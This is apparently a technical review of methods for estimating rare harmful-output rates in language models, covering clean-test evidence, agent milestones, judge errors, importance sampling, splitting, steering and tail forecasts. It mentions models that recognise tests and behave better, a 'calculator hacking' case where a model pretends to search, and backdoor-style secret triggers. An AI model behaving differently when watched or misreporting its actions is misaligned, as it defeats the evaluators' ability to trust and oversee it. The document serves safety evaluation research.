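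The reduction an evaluator needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the evaluator starts from even odds, Λ has to be 0.01 or less. That takes 915 clean trials if the elevated rate is 1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur then compares a clean result with a test that finds exactly one failure, again with 520 trials.

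| Elevated rate μ₁ | Clean result multiplies the odds of elevated risk by | One failure multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

When μ₁ is above about 0.13%, the clean result shifts the odds by a larger factor than the single failure does. Above about 0.27%, as in the top two rows, both results favour the acceptable rate, the clean one more strongly. One failure favours it because a model with the elevated rate would probably have failed more often. The clean result outweighs a failure that favours the elevated rate only when μ₁ is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

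A reproducible failure also shows that the model can produce the harmful output, whereas a test with no failures is weak evidence that it can't.

These results depend heavily on the two fixed rates chosen. If the acceptable rate is a hundredth of the elevated one instead of half, then at μ₁ = 0.1% a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.6 and a single failure multiplies them by about 60. A clean result also looks more useful if the evaluator is unsure of the rate by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the rates 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ seem equally likely. After 1,000 clean trials, the evaluator's average estimate of μ falls from 0.0022 to 0.00014, because the test practically rules out the highest rate and makes the next one less likely. The test barely changes the relative odds of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶.

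The calculation also assumes independent trials, so a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies when many of the prompts are similar. When experts adapt their attacks, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then divide the odds of elevated risk by nine, the same reduction as from about 4,400 clean prompts at μ₁ = 0.1%. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, one failure would reduce the odds by only a third.

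These success rates are illustrative, and measuring real ones requires reference models that testers already know are safe or unsafe. A failed campaign is evidence about what a skilled attacker can achieve, so it does not set a limit on μ for ordinary users.

### Clean results for agents

Some dangerous tasks require many steps from an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line). Complete successes may be too rare to observe, so testers sometimes divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what a clean result at every milestone implies about an agent that can keep trying.

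The answer depends on whether an agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each with a small probability p. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly B · p⁴. If it keeps its progress, it needs four successes in total, and the chance is roughly (Bp)⁴/24.

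The researchers apply this to a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones. A model with an 8.8% chance of success at every milestone would have a 2.5% chance of failing all forty runs, and about a 6 in 100,000 chance of passing all four milestones in a row. With 97.5% confidence, an agent that starts again after each failure has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts.

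The gap widens for larger campaigns. To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, a tester would need about 1,200 clean runs if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none.

Testing milestones separately seems to give a much tighter upper bound on an agent's success rate than testing the complete task. Forty failed runs of the complete task would only bound the rate at 8.8%, more than 1,000 times the bound from the same number of milestone runs. The tighter bound assumes that the agent's chance of passing each milestone in use never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the attempt. A shared cause can break this assumption. If one hidden insight, present in 5% of campaigns, lets an agent pass every milestone, the agent will complete the task in 5% of campaigns, whereas multiplying four separate rates of 5% gives 6 in a million.

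Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the milestone runs cannot show whether it holds. They cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

### Errors by the judge

Let a be the probability that the judge flags a harmless output, and b the probability that it misses a harmful one. The rate of flags is then

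(1 − b) · μ + a · (1 − μ).

If μ is one in a million, b is 0 and a is one in 1,000, a million outputs produce about 1,001 flags, of which one is correct. A tester who knew a exactly could subtract the expected number of false flags, but would still need about 4 billion outputs before the extra flags amounted to two standard errors. If the estimate of a were off by 0.1% of its value, the error would be as large as μ.

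A tester can instead have people check every flagged output. Reviewing 1,001 outputs is practical, unlike reviewing a million, but the reviewers must make far fewer mistakes than the first judge.

Checking the flagged outputs does not reveal harmful outputs that the judge missed. If the judge misses a share b of harmful outputs, a clean result gives a limit of 3/(m(1 − b)) instead of 3/m, so a judge that catches only one in ten raises the limit to 30/m. If the judge never flags a certain kind of harm, the test sets no limit on that kind. False alarms cannot make a clean result misleading, because a clean result contains no flags.

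Kaur observes that a stricter judge, which also flags borderline outputs, raises the measured rate and can make it high enough for a feasible test to detect. But the tester is then counting a different event. A low rate of flagged outputs limits the rate of severe ones only if the judge also flags every severe output.

### Test inputs unlike those in use

A test with no failures limits the average over the distribution of inputs that the tester drew from. To apply that limit to users' inputs, the tester must assume something about how the two distributions differ. For example, using the factor C from the earlier bound on changes of distribution raises the limit to 3C/m.

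Standard safety benchmarks differ considerably from ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The collection consists mostly of ordinary conversations, so this comparison does not show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

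A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, identified at least 98.9% of the examples in each group of conventional tests and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a clean result can be poor evidence of how it behaves in use.

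OpenAI's Deployment Simulation addresses both problems by taking its inputs from recent real conversations. After a model's release, the researchers apply the same judge to real traffic and compare the two rates. They used this method to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. Because they had improved the simulation, they revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

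OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across three releases. A typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behave, more than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect simulated environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

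The simulation was also no better on average than a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but it had an advantage only among those whose rates had changed substantially, where it was more accurate for 8 of 11. Those categories matter most for a decision about release, though a developer doesn't know in advance which ones they will be.

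OpenAI says the method still can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A kind of misbehaviour that nobody is looking for must be more common than that to be discovered. The researchers assumed that their audit of about 700,000 real conversations would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. For the audit to have at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds, each must occur at a rate of at least 0.003%, which is about 20 expected cases in the audit.

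A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) cites this problem as a reason to estimate rare failures by other means. OpenAI's researchers themselves suggest sampling more heavily from conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

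## How can a rate too small to sample be estimated?

If a test of a million queries finds no failures, it can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a billion from one in a trillion. Two older statistical techniques, importance sampling and splitting, get more information from the same number of queries by concentrating the test on cases where failures are likely, then correcting the result to estimate the original rate. A third approach is to try to estimate the rate from the model's internal workings, without finding any failures.

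### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a different distribution Q, called the proposal, and gives each result the weight D(x)/Q(x). If Q makes an input 100 times as common as D does, each failure on that input counts for only a hundredth. The method works because Q(x) cancels:

μ = Σ D(x) · p(x) = Σ Q(x) · [D(x)/Q(x)] · p(x).

The right-hand side is the average weighted result when inputs come from Q. The tester estimates it by adding up the weights of the inputs that produced harmful outputs and dividing by the number of inputs drawn.

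Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers only to queries with a certain odd phrasing. These make up one in 100,000 queries, and 20% of them get a harmful answer, so μ is two in a million. A tester who suspects the phrasing uses it in half of 1,000 test queries. About 100 of the 500 odd queries get harmful answers, and each has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimate is 100 × 0.00002/1,000, or two in a million, with a standard error of about 10%. Sampling from D would take more than 50 million queries to reach the same accuracy.

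The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test equals μ, as long as the proposal gives some probability to every failing input. A single test can still be badly wrong. Suppose the chatbot also fails whenever a customer pastes in a certain error message, which happens in three in 100,000 queries. The true μ is then 32 in a million. If the proposal produces the error message only once in 100 million draws, 99.999% of tests with 1,000 queries never include it. Those tests give an estimate of about two in a million, with the same small standard error as before.

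In the remaining tests, the error message appears with a weight of 0.00003/0.00000001 = 3,000, and the estimate jumps to about 3, which is impossible for a probability. These rare results bring the average over all tests up to the correct value. A tester who runs the test once will almost certainly get the low estimate, with no sign that anything is missing.

As a precaution, half of the inputs can be drawn from D itself, which keeps every weight at or below 2 and so prevents one rare input from dominating the estimate. But the test will probably still miss the error message, which has only a 1.5% chance of appearing among 500 ordinary queries. Importance sampling saves queries only on the kinds of failure that the proposal makes common.

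### Splitting

Splitting works on failures that have milder forms. Suppose a judge scores each output for severity, and the tester chooses levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L₆, where reaching L₆ counts as a failure. An output that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so

P(score ≥ L₆) = P(score ≥ L₁) · P(score ≥ L₂ given score ≥ L₁) · … · P(score ≥ L₆ given score ≥ L₅).

If each of the six factors is 0.1, their product is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, but the tester never has to estimate a probability smaller than one in ten.

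The tester typically draws 1,000 inputs from D and sets the first level at the lowest score among the top 100. The tester keeps those 100 inputs and makes small random changes to them to produce 900 more, rejecting any change that takes the score below the level. A further acceptance rule ensures that the new inputs follow D restricted to inputs that reach the level. The tester then sets the next level at the lowest score among the top 100 of these 1,000 inputs and repeats the process.

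Six stages take 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 queries. If the 1,000 inputs at each stage were independent, the final estimate would have a standard error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18 million queries to match that precision. In practice the error is larger, because inputs made by changing the same ancestor resemble each other.

Splitting relies on mild failures to guide the search toward severe ones. If a model behaves perfectly until it reads a secret phrase, inputs with slightly worse scores are no closer to containing the phrase, so the scores can't guide the search. The estimate then omits that failure, as an importance sampling estimate does when the proposal distribution is poor.

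### Rates over inputs and rates for one input

A tester can use either technique to estimate μ, by looking for unusual inputs, or p(x), by looking for unusual answers to the same input.

An accurate method for estimating p(x) may help little in estimating μ. As with repeated sampling, testers who know p(x) exactly for every input they drew still learn nothing about a rare failing input they did not draw.

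### Rare inputs in small models

In 2019, Webb and colleagues studied how to estimate very small failure rates for image classifiers. Wu and Hilton adapted the problem to language models in a simplified form, where a "failure" occurs when the model picks one particular next token under greedy decoding. They used one-, two- and four-layer transformers and eight input distributions, including random Python code, random Spanish tokens and prompts whose lines spell out "ARCTHEORY".

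For each model and input distribution, researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true rate at which the model output each token, then picked 256 tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model per token, so that direct sampling would almost never produce the token.

Two of Wu and Hilton's four methods use importance sampling. The first changes the probabilities at each position in the input separately, favouring tokens that raise the target token's score. It finds these tokens from the gradient, which measures how the score would respond to a small change in the input. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and spending more time where the target token's score is high. This lets it find tokens that raise the score only in combination. Wu and Hilton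 adapted the steps of this walk from an algorithm for writing jailbreaks. They point out that any method of searching for failures can be used for importance sampling if the tester can compute the weights.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The simpler one measures how far the target token's score falls short of the highest score on each random input, then fits a bell curve to the differences. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction of these combinations that would produce the target token.

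Both importance-sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than the bell-curve method. The bell-curve method barely beat using one best-fitting constant as the estimate for every token. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the one that changes each position separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions, then tested the finished versions on the other four and got similar results.

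These results fall far short of an estimate of μ for a chatbot. The input tokens were independent of one another, and a developer worried about a single output token could block it. Wu and Hilton suggest that a more realistic failure could still be formally defined using another model's output, such as whether GPT-4 labels a piece of code as containing a bug.

### How to score an estimate

The ranking of the methods also depends on how a researcher scores their errors. For a true rate r and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

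r/e − ln(r/e) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. The importance-sampling methods often gave zero because they found no input that produced the target, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026, objects that a tester in real use doesn't know the true rates and so cannot make this adjustment. It proposes a different penalty,

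∫ (t − r) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = r to t = e,

multiplied by r^(α−2) so that the same relative error costs about the same at every rate. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α controls how much worse it is to underestimate a rate than to overestimate it. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the penalty is the same as Wu and Hilton's. With α = 1.5, a tenfold error costs about 3.0 in either direction.

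The paper also introduces an estimator that applies splitting to activations instead of text. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations in the model's last layer, then moves in stages towards activations that would make the target token the most likely next token. Activations can change by any amount, so the search can take smaller steps than it could in text, which changes only by whole tokens. The estimator also avoids the artificial recombination in Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events.

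On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the new estimator was less biased than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token. With α = 1.5, it did better than every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. With α = 2, which penalizes underestimates heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, though one with a limited budget for investigating alarms might not.

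Even the true rates in the benchmark are uncertain. A token with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a standard error of roughly 48%. The estimators' errors were larger, so this uncertainty does not explain the differences between the estimators, but it makes comparisons on the rarest tokens less reliable.

The new estimator's accuracy also depends on the fitted distribution. For some of its largest underestimates, on strings of hexadecimal characters, the researchers found that the distribution did not match the tails of the real activations. The search may also reach activations that no text can produce. The paper therefore describes the results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

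### Large models and constructed prompts

RareTrap (Eshra et al., September 2026) applies splitting to full-sized models and needs to see only their replies. It starts with a list of 200 random numbers, which a fixed formula turns into a 40-token prompt using the vocabulary of a second model, the surrogate. Small changes to the numbers produce related prompts, so the method can search gradually.

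The researchers measured two kinds of wasteful output: replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost completely. Both have a natural scale of severity, which splitting needs, though neither is harmful in the way dangerous advice is. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the successive levels were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. The first three stages each contributed a factor of 0.1, and 33.5% of the last group reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335 = 0.000335. This took 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with the same number would have found about one such reply.

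These probabilities apply to prompts built by RareTrap's formula. The prompts are mostly jumbles of tokens, and Claude's provider blocked 73% of the first batch with a safety filter. Changing the surrogate changes the distribution of prompts and can greatly change the estimate. NVIDIA-Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced an over-long reply to 54.5% of prompts when it was its own surrogate, but to 0.93% when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. Both figures can be correct because they are averages over different distributions. Eshra and colleagues say that their estimates do not show how common the behaviour is in deployment.

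The method can still compare models on the same prompts if the surrogate is held fixed. Among the ten open-weight models tested with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the rate of over-long replies ranged from 0.13% for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The researchers checked four configurations against direct sampling, running RareTrap five times for each, and all four averages fell within the 95% intervals from direct sampling. Adding more stages would let the method estimate rates much lower than those they could check, but they make no claim about its accuracy at such rates.

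### Rare answers to one input

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to p(x), using as the proposal a copy of the model that they have made less likely to refuse. They run the original model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, average its activations for each group and take the difference, which approximates a "refusal direction". Removing part of this direction from the activations while the model writes an answer, a technique called steering, makes harmful answers more common.

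The steered copy answers the request many times, and a judge labels each answer. Each harmful answer y then gets the weight

(probability of y under the original model) / (probability of y under the steered copy).

If the steered copy gives 100 harmful answers in 1,000 and each is a thousand times less likely under the original model, the estimate of p(x) is 100 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.0001. In practice, the weight (here 0.001) varies between answers, and the estimate becomes unreliable if a few large weights dominate the sum.

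Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but these may differ from the ones the original model would give. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the steered and original models' token probabilities and by switching to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point by testing combinations on 10% of the requests, then use the same settings for every request.

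The researchers report that their method matches the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. With 500 direct samples, a tester would miss a harmful answer of that probability 95% of the time. The method also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and made-up facts, each tested on 20 ordinary but leading questions. Its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

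However, the comparison supports the method only down to about p(x) = 0.0001 and provides little evidence about lower rates. The reference value for each request came from 10,000 direct samples, which contain only one harmful answer on average when p(x) = 0.0001. The researchers also left out requests whose direct samples contained no harmful answers. At p(x) = 0.00001, this would exclude about 90% of requests, and the rest would have reference values at least ten times too high.

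For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method estimates Phi-4's harmful-output rate at 5.0 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, it would take about 200 billion directly sampled answers to see a single failure. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate on the same question is zero, although the highest estimate among 25 rewordings of the question is 0.14. The estimate is zero because the steered copy gave no harmful answers in its samples, and the true rate could still be well above zero.

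Steering requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use this method on a model they can reach only through a chat interface. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might need only the model's token probabilities and the ability to write the beginning of its answer. They also describe how to extend the method to longer conversations and to models that reason before answering, but have not tested either extension.

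### Guaranteed lower bounds

If an evaluator only needs to show that a model is unsafe, a lower bound on p(x) may be enough. Nazeri and colleagues calculate one by treating all possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each token is a choice of branch. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Their program explores the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm, using a direction in the activations similar to the one Angell and colleagues use. When the judge labels a partial answer harmful, the program adds that branch's probability to a running total.

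The total is a lower bound on p(x), because it adds up the probabilities of separate branches that the judge has already labelled harmful. A poor guide to promising branches only makes the bound lower than it could have been. The bound can only rise as the search continues.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted any answer that contained one of three forbidden terms as harmful. At temperature 1, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, direct sampling produced no harmful answers and showed only that p(x) was at most 5.2%. With the same budget, the tree search gave a lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷. At temperature 0.2, its lower bound was 3.76 × 10⁻¹⁹.

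The guarantee applies to the judge's definition of harm. If the judge is a list of forbidden words, it will count an answer as harmful even if the answer uses one of them only in a warning. The method also assumes that once a partial answer is harmful, nothing the model adds can make it harmless. This assumption holds for a word list, but a human judge might change their mind after reading the rest.

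A small lower bound does not show that the model is safe, since the program may have missed more probable harmful answers. The evaluator can still get a lower bound on μ by multiplying the bound for each examined prompt x by D(x) and adding the products. This requires knowing D(x), and the resulting bound is tiny when each prompt is rare.

### Estimating risk without finding a failure

Importance sampling gives an estimate above zero only if its samples include at least one failure. Wu and Hilton therefore argue that it is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. If nobody can find such an input, importance sampling will probably give an estimate of zero.

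The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, hopes to avoid the search by reasoning from the model's internals. Wu and Hilton illustrate the idea with SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is infeasible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that string by treating the output as random. If a program fails whenever the first 60 bits of the SHA-256 output are zero, its failure rate should be about 2⁻⁶⁰, or one in 10¹⁸. Someone who has read the program can give this estimate immediately, while a random search would need about 10¹⁸ attempts to find one failure.

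A neural network has no such simple description, so the estimator must model how its activations behave. The main tool is a presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as independent until there is evidence that they are connected. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when two internal signals are both unusually high, and each is high on one input in 10,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs would show each signal high about six or seven times, but would probably never show both high at once. If the signals are independent, multiplying their rates gives an estimated catastrophe rate of one in 100 million.

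The main difficulty is that the signals may not be independent. In the same example, if the second signal is high 1% of the time when the first is, the true rate is one in a million, 100 times the estimate. The samples would still have only about a 6% chance of including a case with both signals high. To correct the estimate, the researcher has to find the connection between the signals in the network's structure. Quadratic Logit Decomposition also assumes that two parts of the activations are independent, and the 2026 re-evaluation attributes the method's overestimates to activations that are uncorrelated but not independent.

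Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated failure rate, if the estimate varies smoothly with the model's parameters. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because the estimate comes from failures that the search has found. An estimate based on activations doesn't require failing inputs, so training to lower it could reduce the risk of failures that nobody has found. But training could also lower the estimate by making its assumptions less accurate, so the developer would need another way to check that the real rate had fallen.

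Such methods need a formal description of both the input distribution and the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is whatever a second model labels harmful, the estimator may have to analyse the second model too. Long answers make the calculation harder because each random token affects all later ones. Wu and Hilton call Quadratic Logit Decomposition an early proof of concept, and it did worse than importance sampling on their benchmark.

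In 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, including Hilton, made some theoretical progress by studying multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with many units in each layer and random weights. Their algorithms, described in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, take no samples. They approximate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer using cumulants, a series of numbers that begins with the mean and variance and describes a distribution's shape. The algorithms can be more accurate than sampling, including for low-probability events. But the inputs follow a bell curve, and training gives a language model's weights structure that random weights don't have, which makes it risky to assume independence.

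### Can any of these methods put an upper limit on μ?

Most of the methods produce estimates, which may be too high or too low. The exceptions give limits for one prompt at a time.

| Method | What it measures | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton's four methods | Rate of one output token over artificial inputs | Estimate |
| Splitting on activations | The same | Estimate |
| RareTrap | Rate of wasteful replies over constructed prompts | Estimate |
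| Angell and colleagues' steered proposals | p(x) for one input | Estimate |
| Nazeri and colleagues' tree search | p(x) for one input | Guaranteed lower bound |
| Wadhwa and colleagues' tree search | p(x) for one input | Guaranteed lower and upper bounds |
| Direct sampling from D | μ | Upper limit with 95% confidence |

A tree search can give an upper bound on p(x) by subtracting from 1 the total probability of the completed harmless answers it finds. To show that p(x) is below one in a million, it must find harmless answers whose total probability exceeds 99.9999%, which is feasible only when the answers are very short or very predictable. Even if the search succeeded on every input in a test, it would not give a bound for inputs outside the test.

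No method that relies only on the model's answers can guarantee a better upper limit on μ than the rule of three, unless the tester assumes something about which inputs fail. Suppose D is uniform over far more inputs than anyone could test, and the model always fails on a randomly chosen share μ of them. As long as the tester has seen no failures, each new input fails with probability about μ, however the tester chooses it. The chance of seeing no failures in m inputs is therefore about (1 − μ)^m, the same as for random sampling. So after m inputs without a failure, a 95% upper limit that holds for every possible model must be at least about 3/m.

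Importance sampling can make the guaranteed limit worse. If half of the inputs come from D and half from a proposal, the weights can be as high as 2, and the simplest valid limit after m trials with no harmful output is 6/m instead of 3/m. The large reductions in sampling that researchers report depend on guessing correctly where the failures are, for example by assuming that a steered model's harmful answers resemble the original's. Those guesses may be good, but researchers cannot confirm them from the estimate alone.

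To get a guaranteed limit below 3/m, a tester would need information beyond the model's answers, such as a proof about its internal structure. The Alignment Research Center's approach uses this kind of information but so far produces only estimates. For a full-sized language model answering real users, direct sampling is still the only one of these methods that can give an upper limit on μ.

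## Can the worst input in a large deployment be forecast from a small test?

A developer who cannot rule out harmful inputs may still want to forecast the worst-query risk, the largest p(x) among the n inputs drawn in a deployment. A test of 1,000 inputs will probably not include an input as bad as the worst of a million, but the highest p(x) values in the test may follow a trend that continues in larger samples.

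Jones and colleagues use such a trend to forecast the worst-query risk. In their main experiments on Claude models, with deployments of up to 90,000 queries, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecast covers only n inputs drawn from D, not every input the model could accept. It can fail badly when the deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test missed.

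### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Its main theorem does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages. Take the largest of n independent draws from one distribution, subtract one constant and divide by another, choosing both constants to suit n. If the distribution of the result settles down as n grows, without collapsing to a single value, then up to a shift and a change of scale it must have the form

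P(rescaled maximum ≤ x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)).

The number ξ, called the tail index, describes how quickly large values become rare. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)).

| Tail index | Family | Behaviour of large values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ > 0 | Fréchet | Become rare slowly, as a power law | Pareto distribution |
| ξ = 0 | Gumbel | Become rare roughly exponentially | Exponential and normal distributions |
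| ξ < 0 | Weibull | Stop at an upper limit | Uniform distribution |

The exponential distribution shows where the Gumbel formula comes from. A single draw exceeds x with probability e^(−x), so the largest of n draws is at most x + log n with probability (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−e^(−x)) as n grows. (Logarithms here are natural unless marked otherwise.) Each tenfold increase in n therefore raises the typical maximum by log 10, or about 2.3. Because this growth is steady, a small sample can help predict the maximum of a large one.

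Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, observe that most well-known distributions meet the theorem's condition. They also point out that regions without data provide no information, so any guarantee about those regions needs further assumptions. The theorem describes a limit and gives no minimum sample size, so a test of 1,000 inputs may be too small for its highest values to follow the pattern the theorem describes.

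### How the forecast works

Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. It assumes that test and deployment inputs are independent draws from the same D, and has five steps:

1. Draw m inputs from D and estimate p(x) for each, from the model's token probabilities or by repeated sampling.
2. Convert each estimate to a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)).
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability S of each, which is the share of D with a higher score. The usual estimate for the i-th highest score is i/(m + 1).
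4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n and read off the score.

The conversion is needed because p(x) can't exceed 1, while a straight line can rise without limit. A score can be any number. It is −2.63 when p(x) is one in a million, 0.37 when p(x) is 0.5 and 4.6 when p(x) is 0.99.

The straight line is appropriate if the scores have a Gumbel-type tail. Jones and colleagues support this assumption with an analogy to training language models, where the logarithm of the average loss falls steadily as the logarithm of the computation rises. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimization, so they expect a similar pattern. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

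If Q is the score that one input in n exceeds, then S = 1/n at Q, and the line gives

log(1/n) = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper by Jones and colleagues prints this formula with log n − b in place of log n + b, which appears to be a sign error. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the version with the plus sign. Converting the score back to a probability gives p = exp(−exp(−Q)), or equivalently

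−log p = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, −log p shrinks as a power of n, and p rises towards 1.

### A worked forecast

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the top 1% begins at p = 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at p = 10⁻⁴. For simplicity, this example uses a line through these two points instead of a fit to ten. Between them, −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third. The forecast is based on the assumption that −log p falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries.

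| Queries n | −log p | p that one input in n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 (forecast) |

For this line, a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.5. With the wrong sign, the formula would give p = 0.99 at both 100 and 10,000 queries, although the measured value at 100 queries was one in a million.

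The same line gives an estimate of q, the share of D made up of harmful inputs. It reaches p = 0.5 at about 2.4 billion queries, so at τ = 0.5 roughly one input in 2.4 billion is harmful. Since the line eventually reaches every threshold below 1, the method assumes that harmful inputs have some positive probability. Its forecasts therefore provide no evidence about whether a harmful input exists.

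The worst-query risk can exceed Q even if Q is estimated perfectly. One input in n exceeds Q, so n independent draws have about a 63% chance of including at least one such input. To find a level that the worst input has only a 5% chance of exceeding, the developer has to read the line at about 19.5 times the planned number of queries. In the example, this raises the level for 10,000 queries from 0.002 to 0.026.

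### Tests on Claude models

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries designed to elicit dangerous information. The researchers divided these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They measured p(x) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

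Sampling enough answers to all these queries would have taken a great deal of computation, so the researchers mostly measured harm through substitutes they could compute directly. One was the probability that the model would produce a particular sentence containing dangerous instructions. Another was the probability of the key word in that sentence, given the query and the words before it. Both miss answers that convey the same information in other words.

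For comparison, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in each test, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p. The table gives the mean absolute error in log₁₀ units, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: share of harmful inputs | 0.8 | 3.7 |
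| Dangerous information: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of harmful inputs | 1.05 | 4.10 |

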